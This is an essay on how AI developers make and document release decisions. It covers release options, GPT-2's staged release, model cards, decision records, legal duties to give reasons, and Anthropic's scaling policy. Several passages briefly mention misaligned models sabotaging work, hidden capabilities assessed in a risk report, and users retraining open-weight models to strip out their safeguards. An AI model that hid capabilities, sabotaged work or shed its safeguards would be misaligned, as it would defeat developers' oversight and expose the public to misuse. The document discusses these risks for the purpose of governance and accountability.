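# Documenting the reasons for AI model release decisions

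## Release decisions and the documents that surround them

A release decision is a developer's choice whether to make an AI model available and, if so, when, to whom and under what conditions. Companies that train large models make one for every new model and whenever they widen or narrow access to an old one. Some of the literature calls this a deployment decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a survey of unresolved questions about the most capable models, defines deployment as releasing an AI system as a standalone model, an application or a service. The definition includes internal deployment, in which a developer gives a model only to its own staff.

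When a developer releases an AI model, it describes the model, publishes test results and sometimes argues that the model is safe enough. A decision record is a separate document, written when somebody makes the choice, that states the question, the options, the evidence, the reasons, the decider and the conditions. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) makes the general observation, not based on a survey, that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often the step in between.

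### The options, and which of them a developer can undo

Most release decisions involve one or more of six options. In the table, "weights" means the numerical parameters that a model computes with. Anyone who has them can run the model.

| Option | What the developer does | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Opens the model to the public through an app or programming interface and keeps the weights on servers it controls | Access, at any time, but not what users have already obtained |
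| Release with added safeguards | Does the same with misuse filters, rate limits or stricter account checks | Access; it can also tighten or relax the safeguards |
| Access for selected partners | Admits named organisations, such as security firms or research groups | Access, if it hosts the model; a copy it has handed over is harder to retrieve |
| Publication of the weights | Lets anyone download the parameters | Almost nothing |
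| Delay | Waits for a date or a condition | The delay itself, but not the time lost |
| Withholding | Keeps the model in house | The decision, by releasing later |

Other publications divide the range of access differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has seven levels, from fully closed models such as Google's Flamingo, through hosted applications and programming interfaces, to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and use freely. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) has six, one of which, gradual release, concerns timing more than access.

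The sharpest division is between hosted models and published weights. While a developer hosts a model, it can monitor and slow the model's use, revoke accounts, and patch or retire the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts these controls with their absence after open release. A downloaded model is a complete copy on somebody else's computer, with no connection back to the developer. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove the files, which stops many casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Fixes reach only those who choose to install them. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards and share the altered version, to which the original safety tests no longer apply. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed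 model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has already released.

The reversible release options are harder to undo than they look. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI began its 2022 release of the image generator Stable Diffusion with hosted access only, and that the weights leaked 12 days later. Restricting access to trusted partners does not keep everyone else out either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists front companies, compromised accounts and insiders as ways in.

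Publishing a model's weights may still be justified even though it is irreversible. Outsiders can audit an open model, adapt it to neglected languages and run it without sending private data to a company. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, those benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues also describe the benefits at length, but argue that developers should set a more cautious threshold for concerning test results before an open release, because they lose the controls they would otherwise have afterwards.

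The reasons for delaying a release need to address who has to wait, since the value of the delay depends on it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a period of restricted access in which sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders both look for a substitute, such as a rival's model, stolen weights or resold access. Each group finds one at a random time, attackers at a yearly rate λS and defenders at λD, and the average wait is one divided by the rate. Restriction gives attackers more (discounted) time with the capability than defenders exactly when λS is larger than λD. With the paper's baseline rates of 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which are illustrative and not measured, attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

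This does not show that release is better. Opportunistic misusers, who would hardly ever find a substitute, gain nearly the full capability from publication. Commey therefore scores a policy by its overall welfare,

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) (b − H) dt − I,

where b is the flow of benefits, H the flow of harms, ρ the rate at which later effects count for less, and I a one-off cost for losses that nobody can reverse. In the baseline I is zero for controlled access and positive for published weights. Commey also examines a compromise in which chosen defenders receive the model first and the public later. It gives them an exclusive head start only if they finish installing their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Each of the four policies in the comparison comes out best for some values of the inputs. So a developer that says only that it waited "to give defenders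 time" has left out most of its reason, namely which of these quantities it had estimated and what it believed them to be.

### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

OpenAI combined several options in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that produced coherent paragraphs of text. In February the company released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the others for fear that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million model in May, the 774-million model in August and the full 1.5-billion model in November. Meanwhile, four partner research institutions studied the model under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both.

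*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's reasons for releasing the large GPT-2 model. OpenAI had found minimal evidence of misuse, had seen a range of useful applications and had learned from its partners' research. Withholding the model had also become much less effective, because OpenAI had already described the method and released the smaller models, so a capable group could reproduce the large one. Students at two universities had replicated GPT-2; one chose not to publish, and another group published a similar model. An early release decision can unintentionally limit the options for a later one.

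OpenAI had recorded its concern in February, so a reader can see where its judgement changed. After months of monitoring online forums, Solaiman and colleagues judged the threat from less skilled actors to be less immediate than they had previously thought. They added that their monitoring could not rule out activity by states or sophisticated criminal groups.

### Description, evidence, argument and record

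Readers easily mistake one kind of release document for another. Suppose a developer has finished Model K, a hosted model that is good at finding flaws in software. The four invented sentences below each come from a different document about it.

- A description, such as a model card or system card: "Model K reads and writes text and code; its purpose is software maintenance, and medical advice is out of scope."
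- A body of evidence, here test results: "With the misuse filter on, testers obtained a working exploit in 6 of 400 attempts; with the filter off, in 131."
- An argument, here a safety case: "More than 98 per cent of attempts fail with the filter on, and monitoring catches repeat offenders within a day, so misuse of the hosted service stays below our limit."
- A record of the choice: "On 3 June the release board admitted 40 security firms and rejected general release for now, because the filter had run for only two weeks; it will reopen the question on 1 September."

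The card, the test results and the safety case could all be complete and correct without explaining why 40 firms received the model and the public did not. The same documents would be equally consistent with a general release on 3 June or a delay until the autumn. In risk management as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the evaluator compares the measured risk with criteria set beforehand, and the developer may proceed if the risk is acceptable. This comparison rules out the options that exceed the limit, but the developer still has to choose among the rest on other grounds, such as expected benefits, commercial timing or distrust of a new filter.

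A model card can describe a model well without explaining the decision to release it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed the format after researchers had found that commercial face-analysis systems made more errors on some groups of people than on others. The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The section on intended use should let a reader understand why the developer created the model, but no heading covers why the developer released it. This is not a flaw, because model cards are meant to help people judge whether a model suits their purpose.

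Later proposals have mostly continued to describe the model or dataset rather than the decision to release it. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed frameworks for documenting AI. They classified 18 as dealing wholly or partly with datasets and only eight with methods, processes or tasks. They consider records of process, such as reviews and the mitigations a team applied, especially worth the effort because nobody can deduce this information by examining the finished system.

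A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so it comes closer to giving a reason for a release decision. But Brandes points out that assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases, are documents a developer writes about a system and do not give a decision-maker's account of a decision.

Software teams have had a format for recording their choices since at least 2011, when Michael Nygard described the architecture decision record in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions*. He wanted to help newcomers who are puzzled by an old decision and, without knowing the reasons for it, can only accept or reverse it blindly. The team writes a numbered record of one or two pages for each significant decision. The "context" section describes the pressures on the team in neutral language, "decision" states what the team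 will do, "status" shows whether the decision is proposed, accepted or superseded, and "consequences" lists all the expected results, including the unwelcome ones. If the team changes its mind, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. Nygard's evidence for the format was modest. The projects had used it for a few months, and all of the six to ten developers who passed through them in that time said they valued the context.

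*Architecture Decision Record* (2026), an entry on Martin Fowler's website, recommends listing every serious alternative with its pros and cons. It also recommends recording how confident the team is in its decision and what changes should lead it to reconsider.

The form only partly suits release decisions. Brandes notes that it has no place to record the authority or rule that settled the matter, the limits of the resulting status, or a way to challenge it. Those gaps matter little when a team records a choice for its own later use, but much more when outsiders bear the consequences. The practice of superseding old decisions also assumes that a team can reverse them. A developer that has published weights can write a new record, but it cannot recall the copies other people already hold.

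### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Someone who asks why a developer released a model may want an explanation or a justification. An explanation describes how the decision came about, including who made it, what information they had and what motivated them. A justification gives reasons that make the decision acceptable. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) develops this distinction for decisions by algorithms, and Brandes applies it to decision records.

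Philosophers draw a related distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates motivating reasons, which a person takes to favour an action and acts on, from normative reasons, which favour it in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer. A person can have a motivating reason for an action without any normative reason for it. An earlier entry in the encyclopedia gives the example of Galahad, who is busy with something pointless because he holds false beliefs about what it will achieve. Nothing justifies what he does, although his beliefs and desires fully explain it.

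The reasons that justify a release can differ from the reasons that led to it. Suppose the board in the invented example had opened Model K to everyone because a competitor had announced a similar product for the following week. The safety case might still be sound and the release justified. But if the developer published only the safety case, readers would not learn why the board chose to release the model. Minutes that mentioned only the competitor would explain the choice without justifying it. A record has to contain the rationale, meaning the reasons that actually led from the evidence to the option chosen, so that readers can judge whether those reasons were good enough.

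The date of a record matters because anyone can write a respectable justification after the decision. Brandes warns that even if an account produced afterwards is truthful, it looks the same to outsiders as one invented to defend the choice.

### What researchers regarded as unsettled in 2026

In an April 2026 survey, Ziosi and colleagues describe a deployment decision as one step in a loop. The developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards, assesses again, and then deploys, adds more safeguards, halts or, if necessary, recalls a model already on the market. Developers can recall a hosted model but not published weights, so if they plan to publish the weights, they must complete the assessments and safeguards before release.

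Ziosi and colleagues treat documenting and validating the reasons for a deployment as a task in itself. They leave two questions open, one of which concerns internal deployment. Developers often use their most advanced systems in house first, and outsiders know far less about how they decide to do so than about how they decide on public releases. Some researchers suspect that developers largely lack internal rules for these decisions. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a failure to apply practices that people already agree on.

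A safety case may not always be the right way to justify deployment. Engineers developed the method for mature technical systems, and it is less useful when hazards are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case cannot rule out a risk that nobody has thought of, and a polished one may create false confidence. Better compliance would not solve these problems, because they come from how poorly the method fits the technology.

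Any written reason for a release decision also depends on earlier choices about how to judge risk. Some developers will not release a model that reaches a capability threshold, while others respond by requiring stronger safeguards. The same test result can therefore lead two companies to different decisions, each consistent with its own rules, and outsiders will struggle to compare them. It is also unclear how a developer should combine risks as different as cyberattack, discrimination and loss of trust, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues leave the recording and reporting of decisions out of their survey to keep its scope manageable, but say they may add them in a later edition.

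## What a record needs so that others can review the decision

A release decision is reviewable if a third party can follow, check and challenge its reasons using the decision record and the material it cites. Courts review government agencies' decisions in much the same way, and judges have had to work out which reasons count and when an agency must give them.

### Reasons stated at the time

In the leading American case, the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. The Commission approved a plan that gave other preferred shareholders stock in the new company but made the managers surrender these shares for what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest. It found no fraud, but gave as its reason that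 courts already barred people in positions of trust from trading in this way.

The Court held that earlier judges had not created such a prohibition. The Commission also argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule. That might have been a good ground, but the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order, so the Court refused to uphold the order on that basis. It measured the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done". Judges may not replace an agency's judgement with their own on questions that Congress left to the agency. They can only check whether the agency's own grounds are sound, and to do that they need to know what the grounds were.

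Justice Black, dissenting, thought the ruling would produce longer opinions and little else, and he was partly right. The Commission rewrote its reasons and reached the same result, and in 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a lower court that had ruled against the Commission. A duty to state the real reasons may therefore leave the outcome unchanged, but it does make the decider defend the grounds it actually relied on.

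Timing was at issue again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), a dispute over the government's decision to end DACA, a programme that protected from deportation some immigrants who had arrived as children. Nine months after that decision, a new Secretary of Homeland Security issued a memorandum defending it. The Court found that most of her reasoning had little to do with her predecessor's and dismissed it as "post hoc rationalization". An agency that has explained itself too thinly may explain its original reasons more fully or take a new decision for new reasons, but it may not attach new reasons to the old decision. Brandes reports that the Court defended this rule on the grounds that it keeps agencies accountable and spares litigants and judges from having to respond to changing reasons.

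Justice Kavanaugh disagreed. According to a summary by the Federalist Society, an American legal association, he thought the Court should have assessed the later memorandum, which he considered a reasonable explanation of the decision. A reason written later can be a good one, but by then critics have shown which reasons are hard to defend, and the writer can choose accordingly.

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights require EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. *Staff Matters 36* (2026), a newsletter from the EU staff union Union Syndicale, reports that on 29 January 2026 the Court of Justice overturned a refusal by the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, to reclassify one of its temporary staff. The Board had never told him whether his merits were lower than those of the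 colleagues it had reclassified or, if they were equal, which criterion had separated him from them. An institution must in principle give its reasons with the decision, and if it gave none, it cannot correct this by disclosing them during the court case. A release record has the same defect if it lists the test results and the chosen option but doesn't explain why that option was chosen over the others.

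It is harder to say how full the reasons must be. Union Syndicale's *Staff Matters* (2018) quotes the Court's view that they need not cover every relevant fact and point of law, because what is adequate depends on the context. Even judges who agree on the result can disagree about the standard. In *Commission v Landesbank Baden-Württemberg and Single Resolution Board* (2021), a lower court had annulled a decision on a bank's payments into a rescue fund because the reasons were inadequate. The Court of Justice of the European Union set that judgment aside, partly because the lower court had misunderstood how far the duty to give reasons extends, but it also annulled the decision for inadequate reasons.

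Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) point out in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that English administrative law has no general duty to give reasons. Judges mostly examine the process, checking, for example, whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and whether there was any appearance of bias.

All these rules bind public bodies, while AI developers are private companies with different statutory duties. American courts also do not apply the Chenery rule to everything the government does. In *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, Stack (2007) notes that courts regularly uphold legislation on grounds that Congress never stated and may uphold a lower court's judgment even when that court's reasons were wrong. The law is therefore only a model for release decisions, but its practical basis still applies, because nobody can assess a developer's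 grounds without knowing them.

### Ten questions and four uses

Brandes turns these legal ideas into a list of what a record should contain. The list applies whenever someone claims that a thing should have a certain status, the claim is open to doubt, and a person, body or rule settles it. "Model K is ready for general release" is such a claim. If nothing was in doubt, there was no decision to record, and an ordinary log entry is enough.

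A reader should be able to do four things with the record and the items it cites:

- explain why the thing received its status;
- bound the status, meaning work out what others may and may not rely on it for;
- re-derive the decision, or see exactly why nobody can;
- challenge it.

Brandes argues for each question by imagining a record that answers only the other nine and asking which of these uses would fail. The table gives the results, with invented answers for Model K, the hosted model whose developer gave 40 security firms access on 3 June.

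| Question | Uses that fail without an answer | A usable answer for Model K |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who claimed what? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The product team proposed general release |
| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound | The misuse filter did well in tests but had run for only two weeks; two of seven board members thought that long enough |
| 3. What material did the decider consider? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The May test report (6 exploits in 400 attempts) and two weeks of filter logs |
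| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The release board, by five votes to two |
| 5. Which rule did the decider apply, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | General release needs an exploit rate under 2 per cent and adequate experience with the filter; the rate was low enough, but the board judged two weeks inadequate |
| 6. What status resulted, where does it hold and for how long? | All four | Hosted access for 40 named firms, from 3 June to 1 September |
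| 7. What does the status not establish? | Bound | That Model K is safe for the general public |
| 8. What must stay true for the status to hold? | Bound, challenge | The filter stays on and the exploit rate stays under 2 per cent |
| 9. Which parts of the decision can a reader repeat? | Re-derive | The exploit rate, from the test logs; not the judgement about two weeks |
| 10. Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Challenge | Anyone with contrary test results may write to the board, which replies within 14 days |

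Question 7 is included because people often mistake "accepted" for "true" and "released" for "cleared for any use". A customer who hears that 40 security firms use Model K might easily conclude that it is safe for everyone. A developer can answer Question 9 by saying that part of the decision was a judgement, which is more useful than letting readers assume a formula produced the result.

None of the ten questions covers the other options the decider considered. Brandes's format starts from one claim and records what happened to it, so the Model K record would show that the board refused general release and admitted 40 firms instead. It could omit whether anyone had proposed admitting 400 firms or waiting until September. Good architecture decision records list the serious alternatives, and the record of a release decision should too, because that decision is also a choice among several options.

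### Conformance, adequacy, fidelity and merits

Suppose a busy employee fills in the same form for Model K. The employee writes that the model is suitable for its intended access, that the matter required expert judgement, and that the material was "relevant evaluations". The release board decided under "applicable policy", and the status is "approved with appropriate restrictions" until further notice. The employee promises no particular performance, makes the approval depend on "continued compliance", writes that the decision cannot be repeated because it involved judgement, and refers anyone with concerns to the responsible reviewer. A computer would accept the record because every field is filled in and no entry contradicts another, but the same words would fit any model the company ever released.

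The computer has checked what Brandes calls *conformance*, meaning that the record has the required structure, the necessary fields contain text, and its parts agree in ways that software can test without understanding them. Only a reader can judge *adequacy*, which the record lacks because its answers are too vague for a reader to explain, bound, re-derive or challenge the decision.

A record could give the specific answers in the table even if the board's chair had promised access to the 40 firms by telephone on 20 May, before the test report existed, and the meeting on 3 June merely wrote it up. That record would conform and be adequate, but it would lack *fidelity*, because the board did not decide at the time and on the grounds the record gives. Rereading the record would not reveal this, but an email kept by one of the firms might. Brandes cites a related proof about AI agents by Zhao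 and colleagues, which establishes that a record written only by the audited party cannot be used to show that nothing is missing from it.

The *merits* of a decision are whether it was right. Two weeks may have been enough to test the filter, in which case the board kept a useful tool from the public for no good reason. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it has adequacy and fidelity, whatever the merits of the decision. EU law similarly treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision itself was lawful. A sufficient record of a bad decision is useful because it lets others find the mistake.

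### What a form check misses

Brandes used his earlier template for decision records to test how much of this a computer can catch. The template is a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a document must have and the type of content each may hold. Validation means checking a document against the schema.

He wrote three artificial records: one for a disputed dataset label, one for an image that a company wanted to publish, and one for a change in a clinical-trial registry. He then made 164 altered copies of them, each with a single defect. Of these, 51 lacked a required property, 60 had an empty field for one of the ten questions, 23 lacked a field needed for that kind of record, and 30 had a broken relation between fields, such as a record date ninety days after the decision. Validation rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required property and accepted the other 113.

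The 31 per cent figure depends on which defects Brandes chose and how many of each he made, so it doesn't show how often validation catches defects in general. He designed three of the four groups to get past the schema. His three further checks caught the remaining copies, but he had written them for exactly those defects. A more telling result is that validation still accepted the records when he reduced them to the emptiest form the schema allows, with all 19 fields that answer the ten questions left blank.

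His stricter checks also have limits. The template's own five example records passed all four checks, even though the records for a label dispute and for the admission of a piece of software had the same challenge procedure, word for word. Brandes also rewrote the dataset record to hide a dissenting vote and describe the decision as unanimous. That version passed too, and a reader would have found it adequate. Only the labelling platform's log, which the person who settled the dispute had not written, could have exposed the change.

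In another variant, a system applied a rule that flags changes made after a clinical trial has started, but flagged one made before it started. The record was truthful and passed every check. A reader who applied the stated rule to the listed dates would find the error and would know where to send an objection. The equivalent for a release would be a board that records a 1 per cent limit and 6 exploits in 400 attempts, or 1.5 per cent, and approves the model anyway. Anyone reading the record could see that the board had broken its own rule.

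### Statements of reasons from online platforms

Brandes also applied the ten questions to a format he had not designed. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes content or restricts an account must send the user a statement explaining why. Online platforms also send a version of each statement to a public database, whose schema has 35 attributes.

The schema can fully record what material the platform relied on, who decided, which rule the platform applied and how, and what restriction followed. It can partly record the claim and what the decision does not establish. It has no attribute for why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive the decision, or how to challenge it.

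The law requires that the statement platforms send to an affected user explain how to challenge the decision, but the public database leaves this information out. A developer that publishes a shortened version of its full record could create the same gap. Readers would not know whether the full record also lacked the information.

Platforms could use free-text fields to fill the gaps, so Brandes examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms, which he took in a random order. All but two dated from 2 November 2026. A language model graded each statement against written rules, and he checked the grades. Only two statements addressed any of the four missing questions in their free text. One platform described a user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which hints at uncertainty. Another told a host how to regain permission for short-term lets. None of the statements explained how to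 challenge the decision.

Platforms also filled in the existing fields poorly. The schema has a field for why the content broke the rule, yet 18 statements gave no such reason in any free-text field, or 24 under a stricter reading that Brandes adopted during the grading. One platform had filled in the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted copying the date of its decision into the field for the date of the content so it could upload the statement. A developer that makes the ten questions compulsory for its staff should expect some answers like these.

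Brandes, an independent researcher working alone, wrote the template, the artificial records, the defects and the checks. No independent person repeated the grading. He did not test whether a sufficient record helps readers review a decision better than an ordinary one does. The 25 real statements concern content moderation, and he did not examine any decision to release an AI model. The tests are good evidence that a completed form can be nearly worthless. The case for these particular ten questions depends on his argument about the four uses, which seems sound but omits the alternatives.

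### How much of the process to keep

Even a sufficient record of the board's meeting may miss the most important choice. If somebody decided in March which attacks to test and what exploit rate to tolerate, the board may have had little left to decide in June. Cobbe and colleagues address this problem with the concept of reviewability. They developed it for automated decisions about people, such as those on credit or welfare, but they think it is relevant to algorithmic systems in general.

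"Reviewable Automated Decision-Making" divides the life of a system into four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. At each stage, the people responsible work out who might later have to answer to whom, and keep the records they would need to do so. For commissioning, these might include board minutes and the stated purpose of the system. For model building, they might include the reasons for choosing one measure of success over another, because such choices reflect values and people may later dispute them. Once the system is in use, the organisation should record what its staff actually do, since practice often departs from the written procedure. For the same reason, the record of a release decision should show whether the board followed the release policy, as well as containing the policy itself.

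A record should not include everything, because too many logs can make it hard for a reviewer to find what matters. Cobbe and colleagues distinguish organisations that bury information deliberately from those that bury it because they didn't think about the reader, and from those that never realised a fact was worth recording. They would keep information that is relevant to the people who may ask for an account, accurate (which includes complete and representative), proportionate to the scrutiny needed, and comprehensible to whoever receives it. Different readers may need different information. A regulator checking Model K might want the raw test logs, while a security firm that the board turned down mainly needs the selection criteria and an address for complaints.

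Brandes prefers a single record, made when the decision takes effect, that a reader can understand on its own. Cobbe and colleagues would have a reviewer gather material from several stages. A developer could do both by writing a short record of the release that cites the earlier choices about tests and limits. No one has tested either proposal on release decisions. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that records may not capture an organisation's business model or its power over others, and that transparency achieves little unless somebody can act on what it reveals.

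### How a safety case fits in

A safety case will often be among the most important items that a release record cites. It connects a claim about a system to evidence through an argument. For Model K, the main claim might be that misuse of the hosted service stays below the company's limit. Three smaller claims support it, each with its own evidence:

- The filter stops more than 98 per cent of attempts to obtain a working exploit, as the 400 test attempts indicate.
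- Monitoring catches repeat offenders within a day, as drills with staff posing as attackers indicate.
- Nobody can reach the model without passing through the filter, as a security audit indicates.

The argument explains why these claims together support the main one. An attacker has to use the filtered service, nearly every attempt there fails, and monitoring removes anyone who keeps trying before the successes add up. The argument can fail even if all the evidence is correct. An attacker with a thousand accounts could make one attempt from each, and monitoring would never detect a repeat offender. A reviewer therefore has to check the reasoning that connects the claims as well as the test results.

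The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described arguments in similar terms in 1958. In his account, a *warrant* is the principle that justifies moving from data to a claim, and *backing* supports the warrant. Brandes observes that both assurance cases and his ten questions resemble this layout. But the warrant in a safety case is engineering reasoning about why the evidence makes the system safe enough, while in a decision record it is the rule the decider used to assign a status based on the evidence. The backing for that rule is the decider's authority to apply it.

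A safety case can therefore support a decision without recording it. The case for Model K fits several release options equally well, and it need not name the person who chose among them because its argument doesn't depend on who that was. A typical safety case would give good answers to the questions about the material, and perhaps to those about the conditions that must stay true. It would not answer the remaining questions, such as who decided, what status resulted or where to challenge it. The release record has to add those missing answers and the reasons for rejecting the other options.

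### Recording who could have stopped the release

A record that names only the decider doesn't show whether anyone else could have prevented the release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes that AI companies record every consequential decision before acting on it. The record would name the people who provided the evidence, anyone who objected in advance and on what grounds, the decider, and anyone who overrode a warning. It would also state whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision and, later, how it turned out.

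Hospitals, banks and other organisations that use AI systems would also record who could have overruled the person acting on the model's output. The proposal does not list this item for developers' own release records. Instead, each developer would publish a separate "governance map" showing who has the power to stop a release or a training run, who can override them, and which body must be told about an override.

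It would make sense to include this information in the release record too, because a general map can be out of date or omit a particular case. If Model K's chief executive can reverse the release board, the refusal of general release is weaker than the five-to-two vote suggests. If the head of security could have blocked access for the 40 firms and chose not to, a reviewer would want to ask her why. Brandes's question about who decided covers neither person, and his question about challenges concerns objections to a decision already made.

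Naming the decider would achieve little by itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that challengers must be able to object before the decision, and that their pay and promotion must not depend on a decision to go ahead. They regard a power to stop something as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. They also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than how many were stopped outright. If something goes seriously wrong, reviewers would check whether the decider disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. They would not condemn a reasonable decision just because it turned out badly.

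The proposal has drawbacks, several of which Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge. People who fear personal blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend, as a surgeon can keep his death rate down by refusing very sick patients. Publishing who holds which powers also shows outsiders whom to pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore show the full record only to an independent supervisor and give the public a summary that doesn't name those who objected. This protects junior staff, but it prevents the public from checking whether the objectors were independent. The supervisor would also need powers that Rosenbacke and colleagues know of no leading AI company having yet given to an outsider.

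The paper supports its case with fifty older institutions, from the Roman veto to the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line. It presents these as illustrations, not as evidence that the arrangements would work for AI, and it reports no trial at an AI company. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

Knowing who could have stopped a release matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights, because those people can stop it only before the upload. The record should also give the date each of them learned of the plan, so that a reviewer can tell whether they had a real chance to object.

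## How AI developers make and document release decisions

Developers of the most capable AI models publish policies on how they will handle dangerous models. These policies are written before the release decisions they cover, and they help determine who will write down the reasons for a decision, who will sign them and who will be allowed to read them. Anthropic's policy is detailed about documents and signatures, while OpenAI's explains more fully how the company judges risk from test results. Both focus on whether a model's risk is acceptable, but the Model K example showed that answering this does not settle how to release the model.

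### What Anthropic has to write

Anthropic publicly explains its reasoning mainly in its Risk Report, which it issues every three to six months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July and specifies what the report must contain.

| Part of the report | What Anthropic must cover |
|---|---|
| Facts | How it chose which threats to assess, and what they are; test results and other evidence on each model; the safeguards in place and how well they work; anything else that matters to the analysis |
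| Risk analysis | The risk that remains after safeguards, for each threat and overall; whether it has crossed a capability threshold; whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why; plans for further monitoring |
| Earlier reports and decisions | Notable departures from the safeguards it described last time; certain decisions to use a model in house; changes to its published safety goals, and goals it missed |
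| Competitors (in some cases only) | How rivals' models and safeguards compare with its own; how the comparison affected the assessment; the benefits of carrying on; what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation |

The required explanation of benefits is the closest thing to a rationale for a release. The policy does not prescribe a method for weighing benefits against risks or require Anthropic to list the alternatives it considered. In a Risk Report on Model K, Anthropic could conclude that a tool for finding software flaws is worth a small risk of misuse. That would meet the requirement without explaining why the model went to 40 security firms instead of the public.

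At a minimum, each report must cover four threats. The first two are known chemical and biological weapons and new ones. The third is sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the fourth is the automation of research, above all research on AI. Cyberattack, the main danger of Model K, is not on the list, so a report would have to discuss it only if it met Anthropic's own criteria for choosing threats. This is presumably why the policy requires Anthropic to publish those criteria.

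Anthropic publishes Risk Reports separately from model releases. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. For example, if Anthropic released a model on 3 June and published a report on 1 July with a coverage date of 2 June, the report could omit that model, and the next report might not appear until 1 January. Anthropic also publishes system cards with new models, and the policy requires a separate risk analysis when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose main risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic decides whether a model meets that description.

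The rules for internal use are stricter in one respect. If Anthropic finds that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next Risk Report must then review internal deployments that no report would otherwise have covered, describe how Anthropic decided on them, and discuss whether those decisions still appear reasonable given anything learned since. The list of required contents for Risk Reports doesn't include a similar review of public releases.

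This requirement is useful, but Anthropic may write the account months after the decision, so Brandes's warning about late records applies. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish anything it wrote at the time.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how the company interprets these requirements. The section on misalignment is structured like a safety case and argues for eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic has considered enough ways things could go wrong. It then lists limitations, describes the review that precedes internal deployment, and gives an overall assessment. It also includes a review of this assessment written by Claude, which is unusual because the assessment concerns whether Anthropic's own models, including Claude, can be trusted.

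Anthropic has since added a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters story of 30 November 2026 in The Straits Times. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, recommended 60 to 90 days in the same announcement. A fixed wait gives critics time to object before the company uses the model this way, though 14 days is less than the 30 that the policy allows for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model.

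### Who comments, who signs and who is told

Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write the first draft of a Risk Report. Other staff then criticise it, looking especially for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic will usually ask trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft also has to serve as the specialists' recommendation, because they don't make a separate one.

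The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any resulting deployment or development plans may go ahead. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission.

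Ordinarily, the directors and trustees hear about a decision after the two executives have made it. They receive the criticism along with the report, so they can see which objections the executives overrode. The policy doesn't require the comments to be signed, answered or published. If the comments are frank and signed, the trustees might be able to do part of the job that Rosenbacke and colleagues wanted to give an independent supervisor.

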